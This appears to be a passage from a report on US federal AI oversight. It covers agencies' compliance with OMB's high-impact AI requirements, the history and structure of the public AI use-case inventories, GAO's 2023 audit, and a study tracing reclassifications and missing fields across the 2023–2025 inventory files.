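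Veterans Affairs had the most work among the agencies described. It filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses in operation, including systems that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It returned four others to an earlier stage or retired them. The Labor Department, which had one high-impact use, also reported full compliance.

The inventories did not always support agencies' claims. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that the independent review was incomplete and the monitoring procedures were still in development. Two State Department uses had no information about an appeal process. The Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed high-impact use had not yet met all the requirements. GSA said it had not needed to terminate anything. However, its inventory didn't sort uses by risk, even though Whitman's strategy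 had identified face matching on Login.gov, the government's sign-in service, as high-impact.

Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security had posted no updated inventory and did not respond. Homeland Security uses an app called Mobile Fortify, which lets agents photograph a person and search for a match in a biometric database. The department was in a partial shutdown that had lasted more than 50 days, though it had known of the deadline for a year. These five departments may still have had safeguards, and may have reported to OMB privately, but outsiders could not check.

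Waivers were rare. FedScoop described only one in detail, the Energy Department's waiver of independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department did not classify the tool as high-impact, so the review requirement apparently did not apply to it.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (2026), a civil liberties group, similarly found "progress on paper, but gaps in practice" in its one-year review of M-25-21. It reported that agencies were adopting AI rapidly, often with fewer resources, unclear requirements and ideological pressures.

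The Agriculture Department's plan listed several problems: limited resources for reviewing the terms of service of generative AI software, insufficient testing of the software's limitations, and difficulty finding out which models vendors had used. These problems were getting worse because vendors were quickly adding generative AI to existing products. Alvares, who helps run the community, shares responsibility for this review process with the department's technology and security chiefs.

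### The case for lighter rules

Supporters of the 2025 approach can point out that the heavier rules did not work very well. About half of agencies failed to produce a compliance plan in 2024, and rules do not protect people if agencies ignore them. The Federation of American Scientists found that AI guidance on top of ordinary purchasing rules could be hard for agencies and vendors to navigate, especially when deciding at what stage to assess risks. A single high-impact category is easier to apply than two overlapping ones. Waiting for approval also delays the benefits of useful medical and safety tools.

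The rules also changed less than the political language around them. In IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards*, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the 2025 memoranda a "refinement and iteration" of the earlier policy. Some protections became stronger. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that the new purchasing memorandum requires vendors to get an agency's express permission before using the agency's unpublished data to train commercial models. The 2024 version did not have this requirement.

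Anex-Ries told FedScoop that agencies had been working on very similar safeguards since March 2024, so those still struggling in April 2026 could not blame a lack of time. If complexity had been the main obstacle, simpler rules and a later deadline should have raised compliance. The continued gaps suggest that many agencies lacked the staff, the technical information or the will to do the checks. The loss of notice and opt-out rights is harder to defend as simplification, because those rights mattered most to people who would otherwise never learn that AI was used in a decision about them.

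## Inventories of federal AI uses

Outsiders could test agencies' claims about the April 2026 deadline because agencies must publish lists of the AI they use. This requirement began with Executive Order 13960 in December 2020. Congress later put it into statute, and OMB changed the inventory questions in 2024 and again in 2025.

### The cycle in Executive Order 13960

*Executive Order 13960* (2020) requires agencies to list their uses of AI, share the list with each other and the public, and fix or stop any use that violates the order's nine principles. Most deadlines depend on when an earlier step is completed, so the dates below are the latest possible for the first round.

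1. The federal Chief Information Officers Council (CIO Council), a body of agencies' technology chiefs, publishes the criteria and format within 60 days (1 February 2021).
2. Each agency lists its current and planned uses within another 180 days (31 July 2021), and every year after that.
3. Agencies share their lists with each other within 60 days of finishing them (29 September 2021).
4. They publish the lists within 120 days of finishing them, as far as law and policy allow (28 November 2021).
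5. By the same date, each agency writes a plan to fix or retire any AI that is inconsistent with the order, and its responsible official approves the plan.
6. Agencies "strive" to carry out the plans within another 180 days (27 May 2022), if they have the resources.

The order did not cover classified or sensitive uses, the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, research, or AI inside common commercial products such as word processors.

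Agencies began publishing their first inventories in June 2022, according to Digital Government Hub's *2024 Federal Agency Inventories of AI Use Cases*. Agencies should have finished the first round, including corrections, by then. In late 2023 GAO found that several agencies that used AI still had no plan for updating their inventories and complying with the order.

### A statute and a longer form

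The Advancing American AI Act, which Congress passed in December 2022 as part of the annual defence bill, put OMB in charge of the inventories. OMB's director must require every agency to keep an inventory, share it with other agencies, and publish it where the law allows. The CIO Council, which set the original format, is now one of several bodies that OMB consults. The council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* refers agencies to OMB's instructions.

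According to GAO's dates, the statutory duty began in February 2023 and lasts five years, so it will end in early 2028 unless Congress extends it. The duty under the order has no end date.

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) sets the rules for the latest inventory. Agencies had to send their lists to OMB by 22 December 2025 and post a public version by 28 January 2026. They had to include AI in development, in pilots and in full use, as well as anything they had retired since the previous inventory. When in doubt, they were to "err on the side of inclusion". Agencies can withhold details that the law protects, but they can't withhold a use to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment.

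The order had let agencies leave everyday commercial AI out of their inventories entirely. OMB concluded that the statute did not allow this, but that listing every instance would be impracticable. Each agency therefore reports only whether it uses AI for any of 20 common tasks, such as drafting documents, summarising reports and writing code. High-impact uses still need their own entries.

An individual entry has up to 23 fields, covering matters such as the system's purpose, vendor, data and stage of development. A deployed high-impact use has nine more, on testing, monitoring, training, appeals and other safeguards. GSA's public page shows five fields for each use. This is its 2025 entry for identity checks on Login.gov, in condensed form:

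| Field | GSA's answer |
|---|---|
| Name | AI for detecting and reducing fraud in remote identity checks |
| Problem to solve | Impostors may use forged documents, stolen photographs or deepfakes. The system checks that an uploaded document is authentic, compares its photograph with the applicant's selfie, and tests whether the selfie shows a live person. |
| Topic | Service delivery |
| Type of AI | Computer vision |
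| Stage | Deployed |

GSA adds that federal identity standards effectively require AI for remote checks of this kind. The entry gives the system's purpose but not how often it rejects genuine applicants, and OMB's form has no question about error rates.

### The community's planned library

Executive Order 13960 gives the community no task, but it allowed the CIO Council to involve "other interagency bodies" in setting the format of the inventories and sharing the finished ones. The order also gave the council 45 days to publish a list of recommended forums for agencies to join. The community was an obvious candidate, since its first leader, Babitch, coordinated with the council's Innovation Committee, as WashingtonExec (2019) reported. It is unclear from public sources whether the list included the community, and agencies did not have to join the forums on it.

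The community planned its own collection of AI uses before the order existed. At a GSA event in January 2020, Babitch said the community wanted to build a "repository or a library" because agencies wanted to see what others were doing, according to Federal Times. Federal News Network's *GSA officials rethink ATO process, workforce reskilling to field AI tools faster* described the idea as a searchable repository that would give agencies a playbook of examples.

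There is no sign that the community ever launched the library. GSA's later description of the community mentions a members' site with past presentations, but no searchable collection of uses. By September 2024, GSA was telling staff that agencies' uses were "being cataloged on AI.gov". The compulsory inventories probably made a separate library seem redundant.

But the inventories only partly replaced it. Babitch wanted to collect lessons as well as examples, and OMB's form covers expected benefits but not results. A team can learn from an entry that another agency has a chatbot for contracting questions, but not whether staff found its answers reliable. In 2024 OMB also asked how teams were reusing existing tools and data, which might have helped others to copy them, but it dropped that question in 2025.

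The community's events come closer to the original plan, which included putting agency staff "on stage" to describe their projects. In fiscal year 2024 the community held 13 government-wide events, which GSA credits with "showcasing innovative AI applications in government operations". GSA doesn't say how many projects the events covered or whether other agencies copied any.

No public evidence shows that the community helped agencies compile their inventories. GSA does not list inventory work among the community's activities, or the Advancing American AI Act among its authorities. In 2023 GAO found that GSA had fully met the AI requirements selected for review, as Washington Technology's *Agencies have over 1,200 AI uses planned or in operation, watchdog finds* (2023) reported. The Commerce Department, which does not host the community, had also fully met them, so hosting it may not explain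 GSA's result. Members may still have discussed how to fill in the inventory form.

### AI.gov and the move to GitHub

OMB created the combined inventory at AI.gov as a central place to find agencies' AI uses, according to GovCDOIQ's *Federal AI Use Case Repository*. In 2025 the White House used the same address for its AI Action Plan.

OMB now keeps the combined data on GitHub, a website for sharing code and data. The 2023 and 2024 files are in one repository, and the 2025 files are in another, *2025 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory*. This arrangement suits analysts better than programme managers looking for an example to copy.

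Agencies also post their own lists. The Commerce Department retitled its page *Super Intelligence Use Cases Inventory* after the September 2026 order on terminology.

### GAO's 2023 audit

GAO checked the early inventories of 23 large civilian agencies and published its findings in December 2023. It found that 20 of the agencies reported about 1,200 current and planned uses and the other three reported none. NASA and Commerce reported the most. FedScoop reported that only five of the 20 inventories gave comprehensive information for each use, while the other 15 had missing or inaccurate data.

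GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, and ten of the agencies agreed with them. As of July 2025, about nineteen months later, GAO counted four of the recommendations as carried out by OMB, the Office of Personnel Management and the Transportation Department. The other 16 agencies had not implemented theirs.

That is a poor record, but it does not directly measure the inventories' quality, because GAO's recommendations covered federal AI requirements in general. For example, one of the four completed recommendations concerned programmes that rotate staff between agencies. Agencies had also published new inventories since the audit.

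### Did federal AI use double in a year?

Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, compared OMB's combined files for three years.

| Inventory | Entries | Fields in the public file |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 710 | 10 |
| 2024 | 2,133 | 62 |
| 2025 | 3,611 | 36 |

The number of entries tripled in the first year and rose by 69% in the second. News reports in 2026 said that federal AI uses had "more than doubled" since the previous year, probably because they used a lower figure for 2024. In January 2025 Clare Martorana, then Federal Chief Information Officer, wrote on the CIO Council's website that agencies had reported "more than 1,700" uses for 2024. The 2025 total is about 112% higher than 1,700. The 2024 file that Das and colleagues used has over 400 more entries, presumably because agencies added to their lists after the first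 count. The 69% figure is better because it compares the fuller files.

GAO's audit found about 1,200 uses at 20 agencies, but the combined public file for 2023 has only 710 entries. Agencies may have told GAO about uses they did not publish, or the two counts may cover different dates. Either way, some of the apparent tripling in 2024 may have come from fuller publication.

Neither rise directly measures how much more AI the government uses, because agencies decide where one use ends and another begins. For example, the Justice Department listed the commercial database Thomson Reuters CLEAR separately for two bureaus. The totals also include plans and retired projects. Of the 1,332 uses that Das and colleagues could follow from 2024 to 2025, agencies had deployed 579 in 2025 and had retired 258.

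The rule changes also complicate the comparison. In 2024, agencies could list common commercial uses as ordinary entries, but in 2025 these uses moved to the separate file, which Das and colleagues did not count. That change alone should have lowered the total. In the separate file, 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant that may have thousands of users in a single department. The share of agencies using commercial AI to summarise long reports rose from 39% to 87%, but part of this increase probably reflects the new format, in which an agency answers once for all its offices.

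AI use almost certainly grew, since agencies, including GSA, also introduced agency-wide chatbots in these years. But the inventories can't show by how much, because a new entry may be anything from a small experiment to a system that affects millions of people.

In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026), Atkinson and O'Bryan ran a commercial detector of AI-written text on more than 3,000 public documents from American and Chinese government-related sources. The detector flagged almost nothing from 2021, but by 2026 it flagged an average of about 5% of the text in the American documents, with a margin of error from 1% to 11%. The signal came from an Army journal and the news pages of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Both are part of the Defense Department, which does not file an inventory. White House science office releases and AI-related documents in the Federal Register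 showed no signal. The study supports the idea that government use is growing, but it can't confirm the growth in the civilian inventories. The detector's maker helped fund the study.

### Following the same system from year to year

Das and colleagues had to match entries across the files to find out what happened to particular systems, because the 2024 file had no identifiers and agencies often renamed their systems.

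They first matched 2024 and 2025 entries from the same agency whose titles were identical, or nearly so once they had removed differences such as the letters "AI". This produced 1,162 matches. They then scored every possible pair of the remaining entries for similarity, weighting the title at 72%, the description at 20% and the bureau at 8%. An algorithm chose the set of pairs with the highest combined score, using each entry at most once. Finally, the lead author read the 186 strongest candidates and accepted 170. One rejected pair, "Climate Change Assessment Tool" and "DHS Asset Assessment Tool", had similar names but dissimilar descriptions.

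There were 1,332 matches, which left 2,279 entries from 2025 unmatched. Many of these are probably new, but some may be old systems that an agency renamed, split or moved to another bureau.

Of the matched uses, agencies classified 272 as rights-impacting or safety-impacting in 2024. In 2025 they classified 228 of these as high-impact and 44, about one in six, as something else. Agencies no longer had to answer the questions about impact assessments, monitoring and appeals for those 44. They also classified 13 uses as high-impact that had been in neither category in 2024.

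Agencies rarely explained the downgrades. They labeled 16 of the 44 uses as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, and OMB asked for a justification with that label. They labeled the other 28 simply "not high-impact", which required no explanation, and gave none for 18 of them. Many agencies reused the same text in their justifications. All 32 Justice Department entries with the first label had an identical sentence restating the definition.

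Some of these decisions may be right, since an agency may have over-classified a system in 2024 or the system may have changed. But the inconsistencies are hard to explain this way. PATTERN, a tool that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, appeared twice in the 2025 inventory. The Office of Justice Programs classified it as high-impact, while the Bureau of Prisons did not.

Agencies reported established training for the staff who operate deployed high-impact uses in only 18.1% of cases. This figure probably understates how much training exists, because Veterans Affairs left the question blank in every entry and Justice reported in every entry that training was in progress. Veterans Affairs has since filled in the missing fields for most of its uses. The question is about teaching operators to interpret one system's output and manage its risks, for which a general lecture on AI would not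 be enough, so the figure does not measure the quality of the community's courses.

Whether an entry improved depended mostly on which agency had written it. Das and colleagues looked at four questions that agencies had to answer about the same uses in both years, on development, personal data, data sources and security approval. The Justice Department supplied 89% of the new answers, and Veterans Affairs accounted for 84% of those that disappeared. In 2024, for example, Veterans Affairs described the data behind its Care Assessment Needs Score, including patients' diagnoses, laboratory results and social history, and listed race and age among the model's inputs. The 2025 entry left those fields blank. If a government-wide forum were strongly shaping how agencies report, their answers would probably have changed more evenly.

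Other entries still had answers, but the answers changed. The Department of Homeland Security's Hurricane Score helped staff review cases and could affect how strict a person's requirements were. In 2024 the department listed false positives and bias as risks, and reported a process for contesting the outcome. In 2025 it listed only false positives, dropped country of origin from the list of demographic inputs, and said the law ruled out an appeal. It gave no reason for these changes. The department retired the system in July 2026.

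OMB also dropped useful questions from the form about whether a system can act without direct human involvement and whether its documentation is available for review. In 2024, only 17% of entries reported complete documentation. But OMB added the question about operator training, and its fixed lists of answers reduced the number of blanks. The share of entries naming an AI technique rose from 44% in 2023 to 99% in 2025, although "classical machine learning" is less specific than the methods some agencies had named earlier.

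Das and colleagues call the result "palimpsestic accountability", after manuscripts that scribes scraped clean and wrote over. They recommend permanent public identifiers, a log of changes to the questions, and a reason for every reclassification. Identifiers should be the easiest to provide, because OMB already forbids agencies to reuse one after retiring a system. But OMB lets agencies delete the identifier column from their public inventories, and 704 entries in the 2025 file have no identifier.
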